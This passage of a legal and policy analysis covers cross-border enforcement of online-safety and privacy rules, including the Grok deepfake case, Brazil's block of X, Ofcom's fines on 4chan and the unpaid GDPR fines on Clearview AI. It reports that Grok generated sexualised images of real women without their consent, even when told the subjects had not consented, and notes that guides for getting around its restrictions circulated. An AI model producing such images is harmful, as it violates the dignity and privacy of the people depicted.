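Grok is an AI chatbot made by Musk's company xAI and built into X. In late 2025 and early 2026, users asked it to undress people in photographs, often by replying to pictures that women had posted themselves. One group of researchers estimated that it made about 3 million sexualised images, according to Reuters' *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026).

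Grok's owner had far more to lose than the owner of a small site. Compliance would also cost it much less, because it could stop Grok from making sexual images of real people and still sell the chatbot. In the model, a provider with a high V, a high W and a low C complies as soon as enforcement looks likely.

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January (Ofcom, 2026). On 9 January xAI limited the image feature to paying users, and three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores. *International Regulators Draw The Line On AI-Generated Explicit Imagery* (Hancock, 2026) reports that Malaysia and Indonesia then became the first countries to block Grok. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January, and two days later the company added safeguards against "undressing" edits. Ofcom welcomed them but kept the case open (Ofcom, 2026). Malaysia restored access later that month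 and Indonesia followed at the start of February, after X gave assurances.

No regulator had fined anyone over the images by then, so the company was responding to what it expected to happen. It is hard to tell which threat mattered most, because the blocks, the investigation, the senators' letter and the bad publicity all came within about a week. Removal from the app stores would have done the most damage, since it would have affected users far beyond the countries that had acted, but that doesn't prove it was the deciding factor.

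The response also combined local and global compliance. Reuters reported that the company announced measures to block requests for sexualised images of real people, and separately said that it stopped users from generating such content where it was illegal. We would expect this from the objection to the Brussels effect, because a provider that can separate countries cheaply can apply a basic restriction to everyone and follow stricter rules only where they apply.

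The restrictions reduced the problem but did not end it. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue counted more than 428,000 posts between November 2025 and 1 April 2026 asking Grok to change women's clothing or appearance. Most came between late December and 11 January. The institute still counted about 33,000 in February and 15,000 in March, although it thought Grok had stopped complying with these requests. But Reuters reported in February that Grok made sexualised images even when users warned it that the people shown had not consented, and in April NBC News found it still doing so publicly. The institute studied posts on X, while the journalists tested Grok or searched for its output themselves, which may explain some of the difference.

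In June, dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and of an American elected official were still accessible on Grok's own website, and people were openly sharing guides to getting around the restrictions, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). British enforcement is weaker against that website than against X. Ofcom determined in February that xAI, the chatbot company, was outside its jurisdiction for the purposes of the investigation, according to a timeline by Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation. The investigation therefore covers X as a social network but not xAI.

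Neither of the two main European investigations has reached a decision. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that it narrowed the case to illegal content in October, after X had fixed a separate weakness in its age checks for pornography. Ofcom has made no provisional finding against X, but it could impose a fine and, in the most serious cases, ask a court to order payment firms, advertisers or internet providers to withdraw their services. The European Commission's investigation under the Digital Services Act was also undecided in early December, when Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, called it a test of whether the EU can enforce the law at all. Vergnolle notes that X had submitted three annual risk reports under the Act without assessing Grok in any of them.

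The slow pace affects q in the model. In January the company faced immediate blocks and a possible loss of its app store listings. Ten months later it faced two investigations with no findings, while each further improvement to its safeguards still cost money and perhaps drove away some users. A provider in that position has reason to do only enough to avoid a new crisis. The evidence fits this explanation, but it would also fit a company that tried harder and failed, since filters on image generators are hard to make reliable.

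SpaceX, which now owns xAI, had set aside $530 million for possible litigation losses at the end of 2025, according to *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*. Grok accounts for only part of that sum, though Clubic treats all of it as the legal risk from Grok, so the sum cannot serve as an estimate of qF. Reuters reported that the company's prospectus also warned of "loss of access to certain markets, which has occurred in the past". Companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a listed risk is not necessarily a likely one.

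### X's suspension and return in Brazil

The clearest case of a country making a large provider reverse its refusal to comply involves social media rather than AI. In August 2024 X closed its Brazilian office during a dispute over orders from Alexandre de Moraes, a Supreme Court judge, to suspend certain accounts. Brazilian law required a local representative, and X had none. On 30 August Moraes ordered internet providers to block X. The company then blocked the accounts, named a representative and paid its fines, which totalled about 28.6 million reais ($5 million). Brazilians regained access on 8 October.

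Starlink, the satellite internet service of Musk's SpaceX, had customers and bank accounts in Brazil. Moraes froze its accounts and took money from both Starlink and X towards the fines, although Starlink objected that it was a separate business. Starlink's assets made it possible to collect a penalty that would have been hard to collect from X alone. The risk that one of Musk's companies will have to pay another's fines is now greater, since SpaceX owns X and xAI as well as Starlink. Reuters noted that it was unclear whether a regulator could exclude SpaceX as a whole from a market or only its AI subsidiary.

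The block also worked differently from a block on a nudification site. Once it took effect, X earned nothing from Brazil and could gain nothing by continuing to refuse. Returning on the court's terms was worthwhile because obeying cost less than the Brazilian market was worth. A nudification site would have no reason to return, since obeying would cost it the market's entire value.

For months, Musk had publicly called the orders censorship and attacked the judge. His objections may explain why X held out long enough for Brazil to block it, but the loss of the market soon outweighed them.

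### AI features withheld from the EU

Companies can also withhold one product from a market while still offering others there. In June 2024 Apple said it would hold back its Apple Intelligence features from the EU because of the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. It brought them to European iPhones in April 2025. Meta released the image-reading versions of its Llama 3.2 models in September 2024 under a licence that gave no rights to companies or individuals based in the EU, after complaining about unpredictable regulation there. OpenAI's video generator Sora reached the EU in February 2025, more than two months after its American launch.

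None of these decisions was a response to a ban on AI content or a labelling duty, so they are weak evidence of the effect of such rules. They do show that a large company can withhold a feature at little cost. Apple kept selling iPhones in Europe and gave up only the extra sales that the new features might have brought there. For a new product, those lost sales may be small in the first year, while the cost of compliance is still uncertain. Waiting lets the company see how regulators interpret the law and how competitors fare.

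The model compares fixed yearly values, so it leaves out the benefit of waiting. A delay does not show that C is permanently higher than V, and Apple's later launch suggests that C was not permanently higher for its features. Companies also have a reason to present a delay as the regulator's fault, since users who miss a feature may blame the law.

### Small services that left Australia or Britain

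The British company withdrew three nudification services from Australia in 2025 after a formal warning about child sexual exploitation material, according to Biometric Update's *Nudify apps face the wrath of online safety regulators*. The services were among the most widely used in the world, so Australia was probably a small part of the business. The regulator also knew which company to address, and that company was in a country with a similar regulator and reliable courts. It therefore had good reason to leave. The services later returned with age checks under a new owner, which also fits the model. The new owner could meet that demand without giving up the product, so it had less to lose by complying than by staying away.

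Britain's best-documented case is Itai Tech, a small nudification firm. Ofcom fined it £50,000 in November 2025, although it had blocked British visitors soon after the investigation opened. Ofcom added £5,000 because the firm failed to respond properly to an information request. The model sets the value of leaving at zero, which omits such penalties for earlier conduct.

Slaughter and May, a law firm, compares Itai Tech's £50,000 fine with fines of £1 million and £800,000 for two other providers without proper age checks. It concludes that the early block appears to have been a key consideration in the lower fine, even though Ofcom counted Itai Tech's late cooperation against the company. A discount like this gives providers a reason to leave as soon as an investigation starts. Itai Tech has applied to dissolve itself, so it is unclear how much of the fine the state can collect.

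More providers stay when compliance leaves the product intact. In September 2026 Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £700,000 for missing age checks and £30,000 for ignoring an information request, and the site introduced the checks. Age checks drive away some visitors, but the site can still sell what it sold before. File-sharing services offer a closer comparison, because in 2025 they all faced the same demand from Ofcom to deal with child sexual abuse images. Ofcom reported that two installed software that detects known images, while four others blocked British visitors. The two that stayed may have earned more in Britain or found the software easier to install, but it is impossible to tell without their accounts.

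A provider can also pretend to leave, hoping to be treated as having left while it keeps part of V. An online suicide forum blocked British visitors after Ofcom began an investigation, but its landing page promoted ways around the block until Ofcom intervened. Ofcom kept the investigation open to check that the block was genuine.

Reports of withdrawals in both countries come mostly from regulators, who seldom announce warnings that had no effect. The withdrawals show that a small provider can find leaving worthwhile, but not how often this happens.

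### What the model omits

Providers act on their own guess about q, which may be badly wrong. An owner who has never heard of a foreign regulator behaves as if q were zero, while one who receives a frightening letter may withdraw even when the regulator has no realistic way to collect a fine. Publicity about one successful case can therefore change other providers' behaviour, at least until they learn how rare such cases are.

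Ideology can make a provider refuse even when obeying would be better for it financially. But this motive is hard to identify from behaviour, because a provider with no assets in the country would refuse anyway. The message board 4chan presents its defiance of Ofcom as a defence of American free speech, but it also has little to fear from a British fine. X's refusal in Brazil is more informative, because X had a real business there and still refused for a time.

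Reputation matters most to companies that need investors, advertisers or large customers. SpaceX warned investors in its *S-1/A*, filed before its shares went on sale, that harmful or illegal output from Grok could damage its brand and competitive position. The owner of an anonymous nudification site has no such reputation to protect and may even gain customers from notoriety.

Personal liability changes the calculation because directors themselves can go to prison. An owner who would accept a 1% chance of losing a year's income might not accept a 1% chance of jail, or of arrest on holiday. But personal liability does not always produce cooperation. Reuters reported that in April 2026 Musk ignored a summons from French prosecutors who were investigating, among other things, complicity in the distribution of child sexual abuse material. It is easier for a wealthy person with a secure home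 country to avoid France than for the director of a small British company to avoid Britain.

Support from a provider's home government can lower both q and F. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, partly over its blue checkmarks, which the Commission considered deceptive. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X's attempt to have the case annulled in the EU's General Court. By then the EU had accepted X's proposals for correcting the breaches (Lecourrier.vn, *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025*, 2026). X was changing its service while fighting the fine, which the three choices in the model do not allow for.

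Such support also makes enforcement riskier for the country that made the rule. A regulator deciding whether to fine an American company may have to consider tariffs, visa bans or a diplomatic dispute, none of which appears in the provider's accounts. Few governments would defend a nudification site this way, so its owner has to rely on being hard to find.

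## Enforcing orders and fines across borders

By October 2026 Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers under the Online Safety Act, worth more than £7 million. Only two providers had paid, for a total of £135,000, about 2% of the amount imposed. Griffiths (2026), in *Online Safety Act*, a letter from Ofcom to a House of Lords committee, explains that most of the early cases concerned small services abroad, which are harder to collect from. In the decision model, the collectable penalty F has so far been close to zero for most of these providers.

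To enforce an order against an offshore provider, a regulator or victim usually needs jurisdiction over the provider, proper service of the documents, an order that covers enough of the world to be useful, and recognition by a court where the provider has assets. If the provider has local assets, recognition abroad is unnecessary. Ofcom can get a judgment from a British court and send bailiffs to a provider with assets in Britain. Brazil similarly took money from Starlink's accounts towards X's fines.

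### Jurisdiction over the provider

Regulators seldom fail to establish in their own country that a law covers a foreign provider, because legislators wrote the newer laws with such providers in mind. Ofcom decided that the Online Safety Act covered the message board 4chan partly because of the site's advertising material. According to the court ruling quoted in Reason's *4chan & Kiwi Farms Can't Sue U.K. Internet Regulator in American Court* (2026), the site claimed more than 20 million visitors a month and told advertisers that 7% of its users were British, the second-largest share after the United States. Those figures imply about 1.4 million British users a month.

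Private claimants can have more trouble, especially in the United States. In March 2026 a federal court in California dismissed the satellite broadcaster Dish Network's copyright claim against Innetra, a company based in Wales. Dish could show only two Americans who had subscribed briefly and no other meaningful link to the United States, according to Bloomberg Law's *Dish Fails to Establish US Ties to UK Streamer's Alleged Piracy* (2026). An American who sued a foreign deepfake site with few American customers could lose for the same reason, even if the images had seriously harmed her.

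A court asked to recognise the judgment will also apply its own test of whether the original court had jurisdiction. Under English common law, a foreign court had jurisdiction only if the defendant was present in that country or submitted to the court, for example by contract or by arguing the merits. Having customers there is not enough. Suppose the woman in Lyon wins damages against Marigold, the invented image generator, and Marigold's only bank account is in London. An English judge could refuse to enforce the judgment even if the French court had applied French law correctly.

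An offshore provider has a reason to ignore a foreign lawsuit, because defending the case may give the court jurisdiction that other countries would not otherwise recognize. If the provider stays away, it will probably lose by default, but the judgment may be unenforceable outside the country that issued it.

### Service of documents

Service is the formal delivery of legal documents to the person they concern. It usually fails because nobody knows who that person is. Griffiths says some providers deliberately incorporate in places where the company register requires little information, and that Ofcom often has to work with foreign police and private specialists to identify people and assets.

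If the claimant has the defendant's name and address, they usually serve papers under the Hague Service Convention of 1965. The claimant sends the papers to a central authority in the defendant's country, which delivers them, often months later. The convention covers civil and commercial matters, and separate treaties on mutual legal assistance cover criminal ones. A regulator's demand for information does not clearly belong to either category, so regulators tend to send it by email or post and rely on their own statute. 4chan objected that Ofcom had not served its notices properly, but the American judge who heard the dispute did not need to decide whether it had.

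Courts in England and the United States can also allow service by email or through a social media account. A claimant can then obtain an order against an anonymous operator and show it to a host or search engine. Service of this kind is less useful for collecting money abroad, because the foreign court will ask whether the defendant learned of the case in time to defend it, and an email to an unmonitored support address is poor evidence of that.

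### The geographic scope of an order

A court can order a company to remove material for local users only or for users worldwide. Five cases, none about AI, have shaped the debate over which order is right.

In 2000 two French groups, the anti-racism league LICRA and a Jewish students' union, sued Yahoo in Paris because people in France could view Nazi memorabilia on its American auction site. Displaying such objects for sale was illegal in France but legal in the United States. Yahoo said it could not tell which of its visitors were in France. The judge consulted three experts, who estimated that IP addresses would identify about 70% of the visitors in France, and that asking the others to declare their nationality might raise the figure to about 90%. He then ordered Yahoo to block French visitors from the material within three months or pay 100,000 francs for each day of delay.

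Yahoo banned most such items from its auctions everywhere in January 2001, although it denied that the order was the reason. It also asked a federal court in California to declare the order unenforceable in the United States. The court did so on First Amendment grounds, but an appeals court dismissed the case in 2006. Some judges thought they had no jurisdiction over the French groups, and others thought the dispute was premature, since the groups had not tried to collect the penalty. They never collected it. *LICRA v Yahoo* therefore did not settle whether US courts would enforce such an order, although the French groups got more or less what they wanted.

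*Google v Equustek*, a Canadian case, began when Equustek, a small technology company in British Columbia, accused a former distributor of selling products based on its trade secrets. Much like the owner of an anonymous nudification site, the distributor ignored court orders and kept selling from an unknown location. Google had done nothing wrong, but customers found the distributor through Google's search engine. Google removed 345 pages from google.ca, and the distributor moved its material to new pages.

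In 2017 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld, 7–2, an order that Google remove the distributor's websites from its search results worldwide. The majority reasoned that removing them only from Canadian results would not stop the harm, because most of the sales were to buyers outside Canada. Google could ask the Canadian courts to change the order if obeying it would break another country's law. The two dissenting judges objected that the order was called temporary but was effectively permanent, that it bound a company Equustek had no claim against, and that nobody had shown it would work.

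Google then sued in California, where Equustek did not defend the case. A federal judge issued an injunction blocking enforcement of the Canadian order in the United States, relying on section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability for other people's content. Google cited the injunction when it asked the British Columbia court to lift the original order, but the court refused in 2018. American law allowed Google to show the distributor's websites but did not require it to, so Google could obey the Canadian order without breaking American law. The injunction also did not protect Google in Canada, where it has a business to lose.

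The EU's Court of Justice decided two cases on the subject within two weeks in 2019. In *Google v CNIL*, the French data protection authority had fined Google €100,000 for refusing to remove links worldwide under the "right to be forgotten", which lets people have some search results about themselves removed. The Court held that EU law required Google to remove the links throughout the EU, and to prevent or seriously discourage people there from finding them by other means, but did not require removal elsewhere. Countries balance privacy against access to information differently, and EU legislators had not chosen a balance for the rest of the world. The Court added that national authorities could still order worldwide removal in a suitable case. France's highest administrative court annulled the fine in 2020 because French law had not given the authority that power.

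*Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook* concerned a post that called an Austrian Green politician a corrupt oaf and a traitor. The EU Court of Justice held that the e-commerce directive allows a national court to order a host to remove a defamatory post, identical copies and versions with essentially the same message, as long as the host does not have to judge each new version for itself. The order can apply worldwide because the directive sets no territorial limit, but it must comply with international law, and the Court did not say what that requires. EU law therefore leaves the territorial reach of these orders mostly to each member state.

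The Australian case went against the regulator. In April 2024, after a teenager stabbed a bishop during a livestreamed church service in Sydney, eSafety ordered X to remove 65 posts showing the attack. X blocked them in Australia. eSafety argued that Australians could still see them through a virtual private network (VPN), which disguises a user's location, and obtained a temporary order to hide the posts everywhere. In May, in *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp*, the Federal Court refused to extend that order. The statute required "all reasonable steps" to remove the material, and Justice Kennett thought worldwide removal was not reasonable because it would let an Australian official decide what people in other countries could see. He also thought an American court would probably refuse to enforce such an order. His ruling was preliminary, but eSafety dropped the case the following month.

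Supporters of worldwide removal point out that people can get around geoblocks, as the Australian regulator complained, and that material left online abroad is easy to copy and repost. A simpler argument is that a fake nude harms the victim wherever people see it.

The main objection is that every state could claim the same power. If an Australian regulator can have a video removed worldwide, then Thailand can do the same with insults to its king, and Russia with criticism of its army. A company with staff and assets in many countries would end up obeying the strictest rule on each subject. The Canadian answer, that a company can return to court and show a conflict with foreign law, solves only part of this problem. Very few laws require anyone to publish anything, so a company can almost always remove lawful speech without breaking any country's law.

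The objection is much weaker for material that most countries already forbid. Child sexual abuse images are the clearest example, and more countries are banning sexual deepfakes made without consent. The American Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish such deepfakes, so a French order to remove a fake nude everywhere would block little that American law protects. But a political deepfake may be satire in one country and a criminal insult in another, so a removal order would do better to cover only the court's own territory.

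An anonymous operator can ignore a worldwide order as easily as a local one, so the claimant will try to use it against Google or a web host instead.

### Recognition by a court where the provider has assets

When a court recognises a foreign judgment, it accepts the result without hearing the whole case again, and the winner can then use local procedures to collect. Courts often do this for private claims, such as unpaid debts, but seldom for fines.

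Common-law countries have long refused to enforce each other's penal and tax laws. Chief Justice John Marshall stated the rule for the United States in 1825, in a case about a slave ship. The usual justification is that a fine is an exercise of government power, and one state should not have to use its courts and bailiffs to carry out another's policies. The rule also spares judges from deciding which foreign policies are acceptable. In 1892 the US Supreme Court distinguished foreign laws that punish a wrong against the public from those that compensate a private person. A regulator's fine plainly punishes a public wrong. The uniform statute on foreign money judgments that many American states have adopted also excludes fines and penalties.

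A regulator can try to get around this by turning the fine into an ordinary debt. Ofcom can ask an English court for a judgment for the unpaid amount and then try to enforce that judgment abroad. In *A (Byrne &) Storm is Brewing*, the law firm Katten doubts that this would work under the Hague Judgments Convention of 2019, because the convention excludes administrative matters and the debt began as an administrative penalty. The United States had in any case signed but not ratified the convention when it took effect for Britain in July 2025. The European authorities that fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, face much the same difficulty.

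Some countries have agreed to enforce each other's fines. Australia and New Zealand do this for some regulatory fines under a special arrangement, and EU countries collect certain penalties for one another under a 2005 framework decision. These countries have close ties and similar laws. Few governments that host offshore providers have signed comparable agreements with the countries that want to fine those providers.

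Victims who win compensation have a better chance of enforcement abroad than regulators do. But the 2019 convention does not help them much either, since it also excludes defamation and privacy, so they have to rely on the ordinary law of the country where the provider keeps its money.

American courts can refuse to recognise a foreign judgment that conflicts with public policy, and they treat freedom of speech, which the First Amendment protects, as a central part of that policy. In *Matusevitch v Telnikoff* (1995), a federal court in Washington, DC, refused to enforce a British libel judgment for this reason.

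Congress made the rule stricter for defamation in the SPEECH Act of 2010. The law followed a campaign by Rachel Ehrenfeld, a New York author whom a Saudi businessman had sued in London over a book that had sold 23 copies in England. An American court may now recognise a foreign defamation judgment only if the foreign law protected speech at least as well as American law does, or if the defendant would have lost in an American court anyway. The foreign court's claim to jurisdiction must also meet American standards of due process. A defendant can ask an American court to declare the judgment unenforceable before the claimant tries to enforce it.

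The Act defines defamation broadly enough to cover claims that someone has presented a person in a false light, so it could well apply to a foreign judgment about a deepfake. A woman with a judgment over a fake nude might still satisfy the Act by showing that an American court would also have found the defendant liable, but a politician with a judgment over an obvious parody probably could not show this.

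The SPEECH Act does not cover a regulator's fine for missing age checks or labels. The main obstacle to enforcing such a fine in American courts is the rule against enforcing foreign penalties, and the First Amendment may be another. A British fine on an American company over a nudification tool might survive a First Amendment objection, because American law also forbids publishing the images, and still fail under the rule against foreign penalties.

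### 4chan and Ofcom

4chan's users post anonymously, and the company has no staff, offices or servers outside the United States. In April 2025 Ofcom demanded a copy of the site's assessment of the risk from illegal content. 4chan sent nothing, and Ofcom opened an investigation in June. In October 2025 it fined 4chan £20,000 for ignoring that demand and a second one for details of its worldwide revenue. In March 2026 it fined the company a further £520,000, mostly for not having age checks. The daily penalties in the table are the most that could have built up by the dates set in the case record, Ofcom's *Investigation into 4chan and its compliance with duties to protect its users* (2025).

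| Decision | Breach | Fixed fine | Daily penalty | Most the daily penalties could reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Ignoring two information requests | £20,000 | £100 | £6,000 |
| March 2026 | No effective age checks for pornography | £450,000 | £500 | £30,000 |
| March 2026 | No adequate assessment of illegal content | £50,000 | £200 | £12,000 |
| March 2026 | Nothing in the terms of service on protecting users from illegal content | £20,000 | £100 | £6,000 |
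| Total | | £540,000 | | £54,000 |

The first row reached its maximum, according to *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act* (Curcio, 2026). The others probably did too, since 4chan still appeared not to have complied when the law firm RPC published *Ofcom fines 4chan for breaches of Online Safety Act* (2026) in June. After the March decision, 4chan's lawyer, Preston Byrne, replied with an AI-generated picture of a giant hamster and a reminder that the United States had won the American Revolutionary War, according to City AM's *'Here's a picture of a hamster'*. He argued that 4chan operates only in the United States, breaks no law there and is protected by the First Amendment.

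4chan had already sued Ofcom in federal court in Washington, D.C., in August 2025, together with the company behind Kiwi Farms, another American forum. According to Akinyemi and Leiu in *4chan Challenges Ofcom's Jurisdiction under the UK's Online Safety Act*, the forums asked for a declaration that Ofcom's demands were unenforceable in the United States and a permanent injunction against them.

Ofcom asked the court to dismiss the case, mainly under the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act, which protects foreign governments and their agencies from most lawsuits in American courts. According to Katten's *Dear Ofcom your case is legally void and will make excellent hamster*, Ofcom also argued that the forums should have used the British appeal process, and that Kiwi Farms had no grounds for complaint because Ofcom had suspended its inquiry once the site blocked British users. The forums relied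 on the Act's exception for commercial activity. They argued that only private parties may lawfully moderate content in the United States, so an agency that does it is acting as a business.

Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the case on 15 September 2026. He held that Ofcom was acting as a regulator, so the commercial exception did not apply. In his words, the forums had tried to use American courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield". He did not decide whether the fines violated the First Amendment or whether anyone could enforce them in the United States.

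Contreras did comment on both questions, and his comments, quoted at length in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (Byrne, 2026), favour 4chan. He wrote that since 4chan has nothing abroad, Ofcom would probably have to enforce any judgment in the United States, where courts generally decline to enforce foreign judgments that violate the Constitution. He added that they might also reject the fines simply because they are foreign penalties. These remarks do not bind other courts, and by Byrne's account neither side had argued the penalty point. But they follow settled American law, and it would be surprising if a different judge sided with Ofcom.

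The news site Statement's *Ofcom Seeks to Enforce 4chan Fine in the US* describes a demand for payment and Ofcom's possible next steps, including debt-collection specialists and an application to an American court. It does not describe a court filing, though some reports have suggested that Ofcom is already enforcing the fine in the United States. Ofcom sent payment details with its renewed demand, and Byrne answered with another hamster, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… spin your wheels*. On 20 October, Byrne was still describing an Ofcom appearance in an American court as a possibility.

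That day Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told a House of Commons committee that if foreign courts got in the way, Ofcom would at some point have to accept that it could not recover the money. Byrne called this an admission of defeat and considers the case effectively over. He is probably right that Ofcom will not recover the money. Griffiths had written two weeks earlier that Ofcom was starting to pursue every company that had missed its deadline, but it is hard to see what that could achieve against an American company without British assets.

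Ofcom can still ask a British court to order internet providers to block a site. Griffiths explains that Ofcom cannot do this merely because a fine is unpaid, and would like Parliament to change that. This limit does not protect 4chan while it lacks age checks, because that is a continuing breach. Byrne says his client has already accepted that it may lose its British visitors to a block.

The case may make foreign regulators look weaker than they are. Byrne says that Ofcom has sent orders to about 200 American platforms and that only four refused, all of them his clients. He has an interest in making the threat look large, and a platform that did not refuse has not necessarily complied. Still, if he is roughly right, most recipients chose not to test whether Ofcom could collect. Dawes's evidence is less encouraging for Ofcom. Of the sites Ofcom had fined, four had blocked British visitors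 and three were running unchanged, according to a report quoted by Tsai (2026) in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case*.

Companies with a large British business behave differently. When Ofcom demanded detailed figures on content moderation from Meta, TikTok and X, they also objected, but they took their objection to the High Court in London. They lost in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog over online safety* (2026).

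### American measures against foreign content rules

The US government has gone further than its courts. In August 2025 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, wrote to more than a dozen large technology companies about foreign laws, including the Online Safety Act and the Digital Services Act. He warned that a company could break American consumer law if it censored Americans, or weakened their privacy and security, to satisfy a foreign government. A company that applies a British rule only to British users faces little risk from this warning, which is aimed at companies that apply foreign rules globally. The letter therefore gives companies another reason to apply each country's rules only to users in that country.

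The State Department announced a visa restriction policy in May 2025 and barred five Europeans that December. They included Thierry Breton, the former EU commissioner responsible for the Digital Services Act, and people who run organisations that campaign against online hate and disinformation. Visa bans put personal pressure on officials and campaigners, but they do not change what a regulator's law requires. A federal judge in Washington temporarily blocked one of the department's policies against "censorship", according to Law360's *DC Judge Stays State Dept. 'Censorship' Policy*. The judge found that a coalition of researchers would probably show that the policy unlawfully targeted people for their views and their work on content moderation.

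Several politicians have also proposed "shield" laws, which would protect Americans from foreign content rules. Byrne drafted the best known, the GRANITE Act. In November 2025 the draft was on its way to becoming a state bill, possibly in New Hampshire, according to spiked's *Why is Ofcom trying to censor Americans?* (2025). It would have let Americans sue foreign regulators for damages equal to the threatened fine and collect the money by seizing foreign government assets. A state could not have done all of this alone, because it can tell its own courts not to recognise a foreign fine, but only Congress can remove a foreign government's immunity.

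A federal version is now before both houses of Congress. It would bar all American courts, state and federal, from recognising or enforcing a judgment, fine or order based on a foreign censorship law, according to *How the GRANITE Act Fights Foreign Censorship of Americans* (R Street Institute, 2026). The target of such an order could sue the foreign agency to have it declared unenforceable. But the bill drops the damages and asset seizure (Alexandersson, *GRANITE ACT*, 2026). It was still only a proposal in mid-November, when Inserra argued for it on behalf of the libertarian Cato Institute in *The GRANITE Act* (2026).

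The bill would change less than its supporters suggest, because American courts would probably refuse to collect Ofcom's fines even without it. It would mainly let a company like 4chan sue first, without waiting for Ofcom to go to an American court, and Contreras noted that Congress was free to allow this. Alexandersson adds that the bill would not help the large platforms much, since the EU can enforce its decisions against their European subsidiaries, which most of them have, often in Ireland.

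Regulators reply that they are not trying to govern the United States. Ofcom's *4chan fined £450,000 for not protecting children from online pornography* (2026), which announced the March fines, says that companies serving people in the UK must comply with UK law, as in other industries, and that the Act does not require platforms to restrict what people in other countries can see. Ofcom's enforcement director compared 4chan to a company selling unsafe toys to British children, which would be illegal wherever the company was based.

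The comparison with toys is a strong argument for Britain's jurisdiction to prescribe rules for 4chan, which advertised its British audience to earn money and could have blocked that audience, as Kiwi Farms did. It is harder to apply to a site that has done nothing to attract British users and merely fails to keep them out. The comparison also leaves out enforcement. British customs officers can stop a crate of dangerous toys at the port without help from the factory's government, while Ofcom's nearest equivalent is an order blocking the site in Britain.

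## What data protection law has achieved against companies abroad

European privacy regulators have been pursuing companies with no presence in Europe for much longer than Ofcom has. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, took effect in May 2018 and covers many foreign firms. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Regulators have also used it against AI companies, including chatbot makers and a nudification service, so it is the longest-running test of what a European law can make such companies do.

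### Which foreign companies the GDPR covers

Article 3 covers a company with no EU office if it offers goods or services to people in the EU, whether or not they pay, or monitors their behaviour there. As under the AI Act, a website does not count as an offer merely because Europeans can open it. Britain kept the same tests when it left the EU, in its own version of the law, the UK GDPR.

Article 27 requires most of these companies to appoint a representative in the EU, with an exception for occasional, low-risk processing that does not involve sensitive data on a large scale. Regulators can write to the representative but, unlike under the Digital Services Act, cannot fine it for the company's breaches. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, takes this view, and an English judge reached a similar conclusion in 2021.

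A company with a main office in the EU deals mostly with the data protection authority of the country where that office is. If a company has no EU office, every national authority can investigate and fine it separately for the same conduct.

### Clearview AI's unpaid fines

Clearview AI, a Delaware company, copies photographs of faces from public websites and charges police and security agencies to search them. A client uploads a picture, and the software converts the face into a list of numbers and returns up to 120 similar images with links to their sources. The database held more than 20 billion images in October 2022, according to the Upper Tribunal's *The Information Commissioner v Clearview AI Incorporated* (2025). Many of the images show Europeans, whose permission Clearview did not ask for.

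| Country | Decision | Fine | Amount known to be paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany (Hamburg) | January 2021 | None; order to delete one person's biometric data | Not applicable |
| Italy | February 2022 | €20 million | None |
| UK | May 2022 | £7.55 million | None; under appeal |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million | None |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million | None |
| France | April 2023 | €5.2 million for not complying with the first order | None |
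| Austria | May 2023 | None; order to delete one person's data | Not applicable |
| Netherlands | May 2024 | €30.5 million | None |

The EU fines against Clearview AI come to €95.7 million. The Dutch authority threatened further penalties of up to €5.1 million if the violations continued, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Netherlands’ DPA fines Clearview AI €30.5 million and may impose penalties*. In April 2025 the Greek newsroom Solomon and its Italian partner IrpiMedia found that Clearview had paid nothing (Solomon's *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025)).

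Orders to change Clearview's conduct were no more effective. Italy told the company to stop collecting images of people in Italy, erase those it had and appoint a representative, according to the EDPB's *Facial recognition* (2022). France gave it two months to prove that it had complied with a similar order, received no proof and added the €5.2 million penalty, according to the EDPB's *Facial recognition* (2023). By October 2025 Clearview claimed to have more than 60 billion photographs, according to noyb, an Austrian privacy group. That was roughly three times as many as three years earlier.

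Greece could not deliver its decision to Clearview. The foreign ministry sent it to the Greek consulate in New York, which reported in September 2024 that no company representative had come to pick it up. The Greek tax authority, which normally collects such fines, could not start because Clearview has no economic activity in Europe. One Greek official told Solomon that the data protection authority had chosen the maximum fine to "name and shame" and did not expect payment.

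Italy also tried going through its consulate, without success. Guido Scorza, one of its data protection commissioners, then worked with the FTC to notify Clearview formally. He suggested that an American judge could then order the company to cooperate (Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI*). His suggestion looks optimistic, given the American rule against enforcing foreign penalties and the FTC chairman's warning to technology companies a few months later.

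Clearview says the GDPR does not apply to it because it has no office or customers in the EU. It also says it cannot comply. Its former chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, argued that nobody can tell from a public photograph whether a person is French, so the company cannot delete French residents' data.

Clearview partly solved that problem in Illinois, where state law lets people sue over the misuse of their biometric data. After a settlement there in May 2022, it blocked searches of photographs whose location data placed them in Illinois. It also stopped analysing faces from servers with Illinois IP addresses and from web addresses containing words such as "Chicago". It could presumably do the same with French servers and place names. The filter would miss many photographs, because only about 2% of the images carry location data and a Parisian's photograph may be on an American social network.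 Clearview did much more for Illinois than for France, and the obvious difference is that an American court could make it pay.

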